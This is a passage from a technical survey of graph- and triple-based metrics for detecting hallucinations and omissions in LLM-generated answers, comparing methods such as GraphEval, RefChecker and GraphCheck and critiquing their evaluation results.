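For CtxSim, ignoring most of the second graph makes sense because no answer should repeat everything in the context, but it is hard to tell which parts the answer should include. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry et al., 2025) adds a relevance filter for this. Its graph method splits the answer and the source texts into single statements and discards source statements that have little to do with the question. It then uses an LLM to identify which statements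 follow from which, and draws an arrow from each statement to those that follow from it. A source statement counts as covered if a path of arrows leads to it from a statement in the answer. For example, "Lovelace was born in London" covers "Lovelace was born in England". The score is the share of relevant source statements that are covered, and the program can also list the smallest set of statements that would complete the answer.

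This method tests omission more directly than S3KG does, but it takes a lot of computation. With 10 answer statements and 100 source statements, the LLM has to judge 11,900 ordered pairs. One wrong arrow can also make several missing facts look covered. Dejl and colleagues compared the method with asking an LLM to list the covered and missing facts, and found this simpler approach surprisingly effective, although less robust and less detailed.

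Omissions are hard to detect even when a program is given the fact to look for. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary contained a particular fact. An entailment model that checked each summary for that fact had an AUC of only 0.640. Their method alters the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability that an LLM assigns to the summary. Its AUC was between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the LLM. However, harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities. After a correction for this, a version of the method that makes only one alteration per fact had an AUC of 0.591 to 0.624. Many of the omitted facts were reasons, qualifications and quantities, which triples also tend to lose.

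### KEA Explain, the forerunner

Much of S3KG comes from *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025). *KEA Explain* also picks the nearest source triple for each claim and runs five rounds of the same kernel, but it has no embedding half. It merges labels by clustering all the labels from both graphs and giving every label in a cluster the same name, so "capital of France" and "Paris" become one. Arumugam and colleagues object that this loses fine distinctions between relations. S3KG merges a label only with its best match in the other graph, though two labels can still share the same match.

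Haskins and Adams tested the program on summaries of news articles, where its balanced accuracy was 0.761 on the SummEval dataset and 0.711 on QAGS-C. The best version of GraphEval scored 0.792 and 0.781. Haskins and Adams chose the best cut-off for each dataset, 0.15 on SummEval and 0.5 on QAGS-C. A summary scoring 0.3 would therefore pass on one dataset and fail on the other. They suspect that QAGS-C's shorter sentences produce sparser graphs, on which the kernel is too sensitive to small differences. On SummEval, only 28% of the summaries that the program flagged were inconsistent with the article.

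The program can also check text against Wikidata when there is no context. On passages that GPT-3 wrote about people, it had an F1 of 0.841 for detecting false sentences. But 73% of the examples were false, so flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.844. The balanced accuracy was 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The explanations are the more distinctive part. To produce them, the program looks for pairs of triples that agree in two places and differ in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). It works out which relations to add and remove, and an LLM turns the result into a sentence or two. In a test on 20 summaries, the explanations for the least consistent summaries averaged 4.85 out of 5, against 3.15 for those with milder errors, which a reader would find harder to spot.

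### How Semantic-KG makes its test pairs

Most of the evidence for S3KG comes from a benchmark in *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025), whose test pairs are made from four existing knowledge graphs: Codex (general knowledge), FinDKG (finance), GloBI (interactions between species) and Oregano (drugs).

1. A program picks a random entity and collects some of its neighbours into a small graph.
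2. It makes a changed copy by removing entities, replacing entities with others of the same type, removing relations, or replacing relations. For example, "increases effect" may become "decreases effect".
3. GPT-4o writes a text from each graph. Two texts from the original graph form a pair with the same meaning, and a text from the original plus one from the changed copy form a pair with different meanings.
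4. An LLM extracts a graph from each text. The researchers keep the text only if this graph exactly matches the one it came from.

This gives every pair a known error type without human labelling. One annotator checked 100 texts and found 99 correct, though two annotators agreed that a text sounded natural in only 75 cases.

In the Codex pairs with removed entities, the average graph shrinks from 13 entities to 6, so these pairs don't test whether a metric can detect a single missing fact.

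The last step gives graph metrics an advantage. It removes every text from which an LLM failed to extract the right triples, so S3KG is mostly tested on texts that are easy to turn into graphs. Ordinary answers aren't filtered this way, and Wei and colleagues report that few texts passed the filter.

### Results on nine benchmarks

Arumugam and colleagues tested how well S3KG decides whether two texts mean the same thing, using five datasets from Semantic-KG and four others. The table shows the F1 of S3KG and of the best of the seven other measures, which include two embedding models, MiniLM and sentence-T5-base.

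| Dataset | Type of text | S3KG | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Paragraphs | 0.932 | 0.875 (MiniLM) |
| GloBI | Paragraphs | 0.892 | 0.816 (BERTScore) |
| Semantic-KG Combined | Paragraphs | 0.834 | 0.774 (sentence-T5-base) |
| Oregano | Paragraphs | 0.812 | 0.800 (sentence-T5-base) |
| FinDKG | Paragraphs | 0.767 | 0.848 (sentence-T5-base) |
| Wikipedia Entity-Swap | Paragraphs | 0.872 | 0.868 (BLEU)* |
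| PAWS-Wiki | Sentences with swapped words | 0.766 | 0.735 (ROUGE-L) |
| STS12 | Short sentences | 0.786 | 0.856 (sentence-T5-base) |
| MRPC | News sentences | 0.692 | 0.765 (sentence-T5-base) |

*Excluding ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, which scored 1.000.

S3KG does best on paragraphs full of relations and worst on short texts, which is consistent with HalluGraph's failure on short answers. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the loss on FinDKG to noisy extraction from financial language. Half the pairs in each dataset have the same meaning, so calling every pair similar gives an F1 of 0.667. On the short texts in MRPC, S3KG beats that by only 0.025.

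The Wikipedia dataset was a check on circularity, since its makers changed the texts directly, without a knowledge graph. But ROUGE-1 separated the pairs perfectly, so counting shared words was enough to find the right label. Arumugam and colleagues exclude ROUGE-1 as an artefact, but the artefact is in the dataset, so S3KG's good score there is weak evidence that it compares meaning.

They also chose the α that gave the best F1 on each dataset, using the same pairs for which they report results. Fixing α at 0.5 lowers F1 only slightly, from 0.892 to 0.890 on GloBI, with the largest drop on FinDKG, from 0.767 to 0.741. All the clear wins remain, but the narrow win over BLEU becomes a tie.

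One half of the score does nearly as well as the blend. With α = 1, which by the formula leaves only embeddings, F1 is within about 0.01 of the best value on seven of the nine datasets. However, this half may be the kernel, if the labels are swapped here as they seem to be for the tennis pair. On PAWS-Wiki, α = 1 scores 0.764, far above the two embedding models at 0.674 and 0.687, which would be surprising for embeddings because they handle swapped words badly. On Oregano, the AUC is 0.770 at α = 1 but rises to 0.891 when a tenth of the other half is mixed in. A swap would explain this, since a kernel on small graphs gives many pairs the same score, and even a little of a continuous measure would break those ties. If the labels are swapped, FinDKG's best setting, α = 0, is embeddings alone, and adding the kernel makes the result worse, which would also fit the explanation that the triples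 were noisy.

Arumugam and colleagues also chose the cut-off between similar and different on the test pairs, this time for every measure. Wei and colleagues chose theirs on separate pairs, as a developer would have to, and some results were much worse. On GloBI, sentence-T5-base had an F1 of about 0.10 for removed or replaced relations, compared with 0.73 on the GloBI pairs when Arumugam and colleagues used the best cut-off. S3KG's scores could fall in the same way on new data.

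The comparison includes no LLM judge and no entailment model, although Wei and colleagues had already tested both on Semantic-KG. These are some of their F1 scores on Oregano:

| Method | Relation removed | Relation replaced | Entity removed | Entity replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 0.800 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.793 | 0.958 |
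| DeBERTa (entailment model) | 0.717 | 0.928 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| sentence-T5-base | 0.626 | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.973 |
| BERTScore | 0.765 | 0.640 | 0.978 | 0.932 |

The judges, which are now old models, were best at spotting a changed relation, the error that S3KG's kernel targets. They did worse when something was missing, perhaps because they were asked only whether the two texts were similar. Arumugam and colleagues report S3KG's 0.812 on Oregano only for all four error types together, so it isn't clear whether the kernel helps most with relations, or whether S3KG would beat a judge on any of the four.

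### Sorting the differences into types of error

The error-sorting program for the lowest-scoring 5% of answers counts two triples as a match if their sentence embeddings have a similarity above 0.76. The Lovelace question can illustrate the four classes into which it sorts the rest:

- Wrong relation: the entities match but the relation differs, as in "Ada Lovelace died in London".
- Wrong entity: the relation matches but an entity differs, as in answer B with Paris.
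- Extra: the triple is only in the answer, such as her year of birth.
- Missing: the triple is only in the reference, such as her father in the half-answer.

Three medical students independently marked which triples from the answers and references meant the same thing, and agreed on 94% of the candidate pairs. The program found 95% of the matches they settled on, compared with 74% for KEA Explain's method of comparing heads, relations and tails separately. Precision was about 85% for both. The improvement comes from paraphrases such as "treats" and "used for", which the older method often fails to match. But the students labelled only matches, not error types, so the test doesn't measure how often the program is right when it labels a triple a wrong relation.

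Comparing whole sentences also brings back the problem the kernel was meant to solve. MiniLM and sentence-T5-base both score the reversed tennis result well above the 0.76 cut-off. A program with a similar embedding model would treat the two triples as a match and remove them before sorting the errors, so a reversal could lower an answer's score but not appear in the diagnosis. Omissions can be missed at an earlier stage. The half-answer about Lovelace has a GoldSim of at least 0.91, so it would be unlikely to fall in the lowest 5%, and the program would never list her father as missing.

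## Checking each triple against the source text

GraphEval and RefChecker, both from 2024, extract triples only from the answer and check each one directly against the source text. This avoids the errors of extracting triples from the source as well.

### How the check works

GraphEval, by Sansford and colleagues, takes three steps.

1. An LLM extracts triples from the answer. This is the only LLM call, and the LLM doesn't see the context, so a long context doesn't make the call more expensive.
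2. An entailment model receives the context and one triple, and returns the probability that the triple is a hallucination. The program repeats this for every triple.
3. If any probability is above 0.5, the program rejects the whole answer and lists the triples that failed.

RefChecker, by Hu and colleagues, works in much the same way but has three verdicts. The text can support a triple, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. If the extractor and the checker make no mistakes, the five Lovelace answers get these results:

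| Answer | Verdicts on its triples | Whole answer | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported, supported | Accept | 1 |
| B (born in Paris) | Contradicted, supported | Reject | 1/2 |
| C (father of Lord Byron) | Supported, contradicted | Reject | 1/2 |
| D (not born in London) | Contradicted | Reject | 0 |
| E (Grace Hopper) | Unverifiable | Reject | 0 |

Most of the earlier metrics have trouble with C and D, but this check needs no special rule for them. A model that reads "Her father was Lord Byron" can recognize that Lovelace was not Byron's father. It can also accept (Ada Lovelace, daughter of, Lord Byron), even though the relation is worded differently in the context. For D, the extractor still has to keep the "not".

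The design can't detect omissions because it checks only what the answer contains. To find them, a developer could extract triples from the reference answer and check each one against the generated answer.

Checking each triple separately can also miss errors in how claims fit together. Suppose an answer is "Ada Lovelace was born in London because her father was Lord Byron." If the extractor drops the "because", the source text supports both triples, even though it gives no reason for her birthplace.

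### Results with and without the graph step

Sansford and colleagues tested three entailment models on machine-written summaries of news articles, which people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. They gave each model the whole summary first and then the triples one at a time. Vectara's HHEM takes up 738 MB of memory. TRUE and TrueTeacher are about sixty times as large, and TrueTeacher had extra training on LLM-labelled summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, without and then with the graph step.

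| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain was 6.2 points, weighted by the number of summaries in each dataset. SummEval has 1,600 of the 2,074 summaries. If each dataset had equal weight, the average gain would be 4.8 points.

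The choice of entailment model mattered at least as much as the graph step. On all three datasets, TrueTeacher without the graph step beat both other models with it. TrueTeacher also gained less from the graph step than TRUE did, so the step may add little to a strong entailment model.

On QAGS-X, the graph step made almost no difference. Sansford and colleagues suggest that an 18-word summary rarely contains several facts to separate, and that extraction may lose some of its finer meaning. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested GraphEval on seven datasets, and the results partly support this explanation. GraphEval had the highest score of all 15 methods, 69.5%, on news summaries averaging 55 words. On three medical datasets with claims of 12 to 14 words, it scored between 60.7% and 68.4%, each time below MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking. But MiniCheck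 also scored higher on SummEval, 74.8% to 69.7%, so length does not fully explain the results.

The GraphEval experiment doesn't show that triples are necessary, because it compared checking triples only with checking the whole summary at once. Laban and colleagues had already found that an entailment model does much better when it compares sentences instead of whole texts. Sansford and colleagues object that a sentence checked alone may not name the person it's about. If "John Doe" appears only as "he", the model can't tell who the sentence is about, whereas coreference resolution puts the name in every triple. This is a good argument for resolving pronouns, but a program could do that and still check sentences instead of triples.

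Failed triples can be used to correct answers. In GraphCorrect, an extension of GraphEval, an LLM rewrites each failed triple using the context, and a second call inserts the corrections into the answer. After this, between 54% and 70% of the summaries that had failed GraphEval passed it. Asking an LLM to correct the whole summary did worse in seven of nine comparisons. However, GraphEval was used both to find the errors and to check the corrections, so a false alarm that disappears after rewording also counts as a success. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a manual assessment.

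### Combining the verdicts

GraphEval's rule that one failure condemns the answer is sensible if a single falsehood makes an answer unacceptable. But it also gives the checker many chances to reject a good answer by mistake. If the checker wrongly rejects a supported triple with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a fully supported answer with n triples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, this gives:

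| Triples in the answer | Chance of rejecting a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Ten triples is not many, since Chen and colleagues counted an average of nine model calls per item for GraphEval on ExpertQA, where the claims average only 26 words. The error rate per triple would have to be about 0.5% to keep the chance of rejecting a good ten-triple answer at 5%. A developer could lower the error rate toward that level by raising the hallucination probability at which a triple fails, but the checker would then miss more false triples. GraphEval uses a cut-off of 0.5 regardless of the number of triples.

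Real mistakes are probably correlated. A checker that misreads one passage may reject several triples that depend on it, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer answers and makes 40% an overestimate. But 5% is optimistic. The best checkers that Hu and colleagues tested mislabeled about one triple in five when choosing among three labels, though not all of those mistakes were false alarms.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. As in HalluGraph, one false claim can have little effect on the score when an answer contains many true ones. *HalluScan* (2026) computes a hallucination score as 1 minus the average entailment probability of an answer's claims. If nine claims have a probability of 0.95 and one false claim has 0.05, the score is 0.14, the same as if all ten had a probability of 0.86. An average is therefore better for comparing two RAG systems over many answers than for deciding whether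 to show a patient a particular answer about dosage.

Checking with three verdicts also requires a rule for unverifiable triples. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims, ranks the verdicts. A claim is refuted if any part is refuted, uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported only if every part is supported. Another passage in the paper describes a majority vote, which would accept a claim with two true parts and one false one. RefChecker can report the share of each verdict or use a strict ranking like the one in *CREDENCE*.

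The third verdict is particularly useful for separating faithfulness from correctness. If an answer adds Lovelace's true year of birth, 1815, the unverifiable triple should count against its faithfulness. For correctness, a developer could count only contradicted triples as errors, so that true extra detail doesn't lower the score. But an invented detail wouldn't lower it either if the reference answer didn't mention the subject.

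### Triples, sentences and whole answers

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether triples are better than other units. They gave 300 questions and tasks to seven LLMs and collected 2,100 answers. The LLM received no context in a third of the cases, retrieved web passages in another third, and a clean source text in the rest. When there was no context, the checkers used a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, so that part of the test measures something closer to correctness than to faithfulness.

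Claude 2 extracted about 11,000 triples from the answers, and six annotators labelled them as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Two annotators labelled 23% of the triples and agreed on 95% of those. The share of contradicted triples was 25% in answers given without context, 13% in those given with retrieved passages and 6% in those given with a clean source.

The researchers then had seven checkers judge the same answers whole, by sentence, by short phrase and by triple. They combined the verdicts with the strict ranking and computed macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. Four of the checkers scored as follows:

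| Checker | Whole answer | Sentences | Short phrases | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (small model) | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI (small model) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |

Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from checking triples instead of whole answers. In their detailed figures, the average is 7.7 points across all seven checkers and 9.9 without Claude 2, which did worse with triples. Most of the improvement doesn't require a graph, since splitting the answer into sentences accounts for 5.0 of the 7.7 points. Replacing sentences with triples adds only 2.6 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

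The gain also depends on the checker. AlignScore improved by 11.6 points and GPT-4 by 2.9, apparently because a strong LLM can find the claims in an answer by itself, while a small model needs to be given them one at a time. Checking short phrases worked no better on average than checking whole answers, partly because the phrases overlap, so one mistake can be counted several times.

Other studies of splitting claims report equally mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) split each claim into two to four facts and required the document to support all of them. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while some small checkers improved and others got worse. Splitting also multiplied the running time and cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against it until it brings a clear benefit. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also notes that the effect varies with the text's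 length and the checker's strength.

Splitting a claim helps most when one false part is hidden among true ones. In an example from *CREDENCE*, a biomedical claim contains three assertions. Two have strong evidence, but the verdict depends on the third, which is about the cause of a kind of nerve-cell degeneration. An entailment model misjudged the whole claim, apparently because of the strong evidence for the other two assertions, but judged it correctly after the split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a checker accepts an unsplit claim because the evidence supports part of it.

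But each part also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim helped when annotators had matched evidence to each part and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Splitting could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was for the whole claim or the verdicts were noisy. RefChecker's small checkers can have this problem because they can't read a long context at once. RefChecker cuts the context into pieces of, for example, 200 tokens and combines the results. If a triple needs facts from two pieces, neither piece alone supports it.

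Mistakes in splitting the text may matter less than mistakes in checking it. *VetScore* (2026), a metric for answers to veterinary questions, splits text into plain-language claims. Its developers examined 120 segments by hand and found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting these problems changed the affected segments' scores by 0.07 on average. They found no omissions, but triples are more restrictive than sentences and lose details such as dates and conditions more easily.

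### GPT-4 or a small model as the checker

To test RefChecker's whole procedure with different models, Hu and colleagues computed the share of triples in each answer that were contradicted or unverifiable, and compared it with the share according to the annotators. They did the same for three earlier methods:

- SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with other answers from the same LLM.
- FActScore splits the answer into short facts, which ChatGPT checks against the source.
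- FacTool also splits the answer, but GPT-4 does both the splitting and the checking.

The Pearson correlations with the annotators were:

| Method | No context | Retrieved passages | Clean source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| FActScore | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FacTool | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| RefChecker: Claude 2 extracts, GPT-4 checks | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RefChecker: Mistral extracts, AlignScore checks | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

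The first RefChecker setup, which its developers present as the best, relies on an LLM judge, GPT-4. In the second, a trained version of Mistral 7B extracts the triples and a model with 356 million parameters gives the verdicts. This second setup beats all three earlier methods in every column, which is good evidence that a small checker can be useful.

When the extractor and the checker both change, their effects can't be separated. With Mistral as the extractor, replacing GPT-4 with the small checker AlignScore lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.76 without context, from 0.67 to 0.54 with retrieved passages, and from 0.56 to 0.46 with a clean source. AlignScore was therefore clearly worse in the last two settings, which measure faithfulness. The extractor also affected the results. When GPT-4 checked answers based on retrieved passages, the correlation was 0.67 with Mistral's triples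 and only 0.53 with Claude 2's.

The comparison with the earlier methods favours RefChecker in two ways. First, FActScore used the weaker ChatGPT as its checker, so the comparison with FacTool is fairer. Second, the annotators' shares are calculated from triples, so a method that divides the answer differently will get different shares even if its verdicts are right. For example, if one false sentence makes up a third of an answer's sentences but yields half its triples, a perfect sentence checker would mark a third of the answer as false, while the annotators' share would be half.

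An LLM checker may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the source. In the Lovelace example, it might accept 1815 as faithful because it learned the date in training. Hu and colleagues tested for this by hiding the subject or object of a triple wherever it appeared in the source, so that the right verdict became "unverifiable". On answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from retrieved passages, RoBERTa-NLI gave this verdict for 80% of the triples, GPT-4 for 35% and Claude 2 for 20%. The LLMs' prompt included an instruction not to use their own knowledge. Current LLMs may follow it better.

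Later users of RefChecker have often continued to use an LLM both to extract the triples and to check them. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses one 70-billion-parameter Llama model for both steps. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a contest to find hallucinated words in several languages, uses Claude for both steps and takes the source text from Google searches. A model that misunderstands a sentence when extracting a triple may then misunderstand the source in the same way.

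Small checkers have improved since 2024. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets for checking claims against documents, *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. Qwen3-32B, a general LLM more than four times as large, scores 77.6%. These results are for ordinary claims, so they don't show how well either model would check triples.

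If there is no source text, a program can compare the triples with other answers. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) asks the LLM the same question several times, extracts a graph from each answer and gives every triple in the first answer a hallucination score based on the other answers. This measures consistency, so it would miss a false claim that the LLM repeats every time.

### GraphEval+ and the graph of the source

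GraphEval+ adds a graph of the source to GraphEval. Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, extracts triples from both texts, finds the source triples most similar to each answer triple and gives only those to the entailment model. The aim was to spare the model a long text, which entailment models handle badly. The results on SummEval were:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM on the whole summary | 66% |
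| HHEM with GraphEval | 71.5% |
| HHEM with GraphEval+ | 53% |
| HHEM on single sentences | 67% |
| HHEM on sentences with their neighbours | 70% |

The last two methods use no triples. A program replaces pronouns with names, and then one method checks each sentence alone while the other checks it with the sentences before and after it. These methods took about 30 minutes, compared with eight hours for GraphEval+, and the better one came within 1.5 points of GraphEval. This supports the suspicion that most of GraphEval's benefit comes from checking small pieces of text with pronouns replaced by names.

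However, the comparison is not exact, because Agrawal copied the first two figures from the GraphEval paper instead of running those methods again. The checkers may also have been different. The notes on the new runs mention a T5 model, while Sansford and colleagues used a version of HHEM built on a different model, DeBERTa.

GraphEval+ did little better than guessing. Agrawal's explanation is that the program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. This would certainly lower the score, but a simple calculation shows how many failures it would take. Suppose extraction failed for a share f of the summaries, equally often for good and bad ones, and the method otherwise matched GraphEval's 71.5%. Rejecting everything gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the overall result would be

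0.5 × f + 0.715 × (1 − f)

which equals 0.53 only if f is about 0.86. So either extraction failed for most of the summaries, or it failed much more often for the good ones, or there was another problem. One possibility is that the extractor missed relevant facts in the source. The entailment model would then have no way to find them, because it no longer saw the original text.

The result therefore shows that this program worked badly and that a second extraction step gives a metric another way to fail, but not that a graph of the source is always harmful. Haskins and Adams used graphs of both texts, with a cut-off tuned to the same dataset, and did better than GraphEval with HHEM or TRUE. They also describe FactAlign, a 2024 method that compares each answer triple with all the source triples by embedding similarity. If no source triple is close enough, FactAlign flags a hallucination and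 uses an entailment model to separate contradictions from unsupported additions. To measure the effect of the second graph alone, someone would have to run GraphEval with and without it, using the same checker and treating failed extractions as missing results.

Agrawal was mainly interested in a visual display for human reviewers, where the source graph has a clearer purpose. The display positions each claim from the answer by its entailment score and its similarity to the source, colours it by reliability, and links it to the nearest source claims. A reviewer can then see which part of the source to read.

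### Trained models that use both graphs

Another approach is to train a model on graphs of the source and the text being checked, so that it learns which differences matter. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this for summaries before LLMs were common in evaluation. Its graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), in which nodes are concepts and edges show their roles. In one example, an article reports that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary has Trump saying he will fire him. Only the article's graph contains a node for "consider".

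FactGraph selects the five sentences in the article most similar to the summary sentence. A parser turns them and the summary into graphs, one neural network encodes the graphs, and another encodes the texts. A classifier combines the two encodings and labels the summary as factual or not. FactGraph was trained on 8,667 human-labeled summaries.

FactGraph had a balanced accuracy of 87.6% on the test set, compared with 83.9% for FactCC+, a text classifier trained on the same labels and on synthetic examples. But FactGraph scored only 76.0% on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 69.9% on those from the BBC. The overall score is probably higher than both because one source has mostly factual summaries and the other mostly false ones, so a classifier can gain by recognizing the source. FactCC+ still did worse than FactGraph on each source, scoring 68.0% and 58.3% respectively.

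Most of the performance came from the text. On the development set, the model scored 77.7% with graphs only, 88.4% with text only and 91.2% with both. Adding graphs to the text therefore gained 2.8 points, or about eight of the set's 300 summaries. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that AMR leaves out details such as verb tense, which the text supplies.

A plain, untrained measure of overlap between AMR graphs was nearly useless as a direct score. Its correlation with human judgments was between 0.07 and 0.13, no better than that of common word-overlap measures. The graphs were more useful as extra input to a trained model, FactGraph, whose correlation reached 0.35.

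A second version of FactGraph judges each edge of the summary graph and rejects the summary if any edge fails, as GraphEval does with triples. On a set of BBC summaries, it scored 81.1%, compared with 74.9% for the version that judges the whole sentence. The edge-level version had human labels showing which words were wrong, so it could learn from errors on individual edges, whereas GraphEval's entailment models were not trained on triples.

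In GraphCheck, by Chen and colleagues, an LLM extracts triples from the claim and the document, and a graph neural network turns each of the two resulting graphs into a vector. The network repeatedly updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, so information can travel along several relations. A second LLM then receives both graph vectors along with the full texts and predicts whether the document supports the claim. Chen and colleagues trained only the graph network and the layer that connects it to the second LLM, using 14,000 synthetic examples.

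Averaged over seven datasets, balanced accuracy was:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 65.3% |
| GraphCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B alone | 63.6% |
| GraphCheck with Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% |
| MiniCheck | 68.1% |
| GraphEval | 65.1% |

GraphCheck is clearly better than the same LLMs without it, but the graphs may not explain all of the improvement. GraphCheck was trained on 14,000 examples, while the plain LLMs had no training for this task. A fairer test would train a similar add-on that receives the texts but no graphs. This test is most needed on SummEval and the CNN summaries, where plain Llama scored only 57.6% and 53.5%. Scores that close to guessing suggest that the LLM was accepting or rejecting almost everything, which training could correct without any graph.

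The graphs also lowered some scores. On PubHealth, a dataset of short health claims, Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues think the LLM already handled these short texts well and the graph interfered. For the summaries of more than 50 words, they blame facts lost during extraction. In one case, a small extractor left out the day and the reason for a cancelled exam, and GraphCheck gave the wrong verdict even though the LLM also had the full document.

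GraphCheck judges each claim once, whereas GraphEval judges each triple separately. Chen and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds per item for GraphCheck, 0.51 for GraphEval and 7.1 for GPT-4. The times for GraphCheck and GraphEval probably exclude extraction, since even RefChecker's small extractor took longer. Unlike GraphEval, GraphCheck also has to extract triples from the whole document.

That problem doesn't arise if the source is already a knowledge graph. *KG-Guard* (2026) covers systems that answer questions by naming one or more entities from such a graph. Its detector processes the relevant part of the graph once and marks which answer entities are wrong, so it doesn't need an extractor, which could miss facts.

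## How graph metrics compare with LLM-judged metrics

Few researchers have run a graph metric and an LLM judge on the same answers. The tests of HalluGraph, S3KG, GraphEval and GraphEval+ included no LLM judge. Dong and colleagues compared their path and cluster scores with Ragas, but their comparison doesn't show which agrees better with people. RefChecker beat two methods in which an LLM checks short facts, but its main version also uses an LLM, GPT-4, as the checker, so that result doesn't compare a graph metric with an LLM judge.

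In tests by Chen and colleagues, GraphEval scored almost the same on average as Llama 3.3 70B alone, and in tests by Jia and colleagues, RefChecker scored almost the same as Ragas. Breaking an answer into triples therefore made little difference on average in these two comparisons, though it may have helped with some kinds of error and hurt with others.

### A trained graph detector

*KG-Guard* reports the clearest win for a graph method over LLM judges, on the narrow task of marking wrong entities in answers drawn from a knowledge graph. On WebQSP, a set of real search queries, KG-Guard had an F1 of 82.0, compared with 59.2 for GPT-5-mini judging the same answers. About 85% of GPT-5-mini's flags were right, but it found only 45% of the wrong entities.

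On two other datasets the lead was much smaller, 87.4 to 84.2 and 84.3 to 82.6. More than 71% of the answers in those datasets are wrong, so a program that flags every answer would score an F1 of 83.5 on both. The judge scored slightly above that on the first dataset and slightly below it on the second.

KG-Guard had two advantages over the judges. It was trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same question-answering system, while the judges had no training for the task. It could also learn what the benchmark's lists of accepted answers tend to include, which helps because the labels count an entity as wrong if it isn't on the list, even if the graph seems to support it. Training doesn't fully explain KG-Guard's results, because a text classifier trained on the same labels scored only 63.7 on WebQSP. But with a different question-answering system, GPT-5-mini came first and KG-Guard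 second.

### Embedding links on human-labelled answers

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used human labels but no LLM judge. Its method links each sentence of an answer to the retrieved passages with an embedding similarity of at least 0.4, then computes five measures, such as the share of sentences with a link. On 875 test answers from six LLMs, the five measures together had an AUC of 0.556, and the share of linked sentences alone had an AUC of 0.589.

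For GPT-3.5 the AUC was 0.244, so its hallucinated answers usually scored higher than its faithful ones. Only about 11 of its 141 test answers contained a hallucination, so this figure is imprecise. A hallucinated answer can score high when its wording follows the passages closely. This happened with a GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, which got a perfect score.

Shen also reversed the score for the GPT models and Mistral, which raised the overall AUC to 0.669. This increase is weak evidence that the score detects hallucinations, because most of it probably comes from separating groups of models that hallucinate at different rates. The AUC was 0.524 within the Llama group and 0.509 within the other group.

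Shen's graph contains sentences instead of triples, but Dong and colleagues use the same embedding model to link entities. Their stricter threshold of 0.7 would remove some false links, but not those between texts with nearly the same wording.

### Checks derived from an ontology

An ontology is a machine-readable description of the types of things in a knowledge graph and the relations that can join them. It might include the rules that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. A program can then use these rules, without any source text, to flag an answer that gives a city a birth date.

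In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested such checks on LLM agents that answer questions by writing database queries. Seven LLMs gave 4,410 answers to 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. The researchers compared UniProt's published ontology with one that a program derived from the data. They also had each agent's own LLM act as a judge, reading the question, the query, the results and the answer.

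| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

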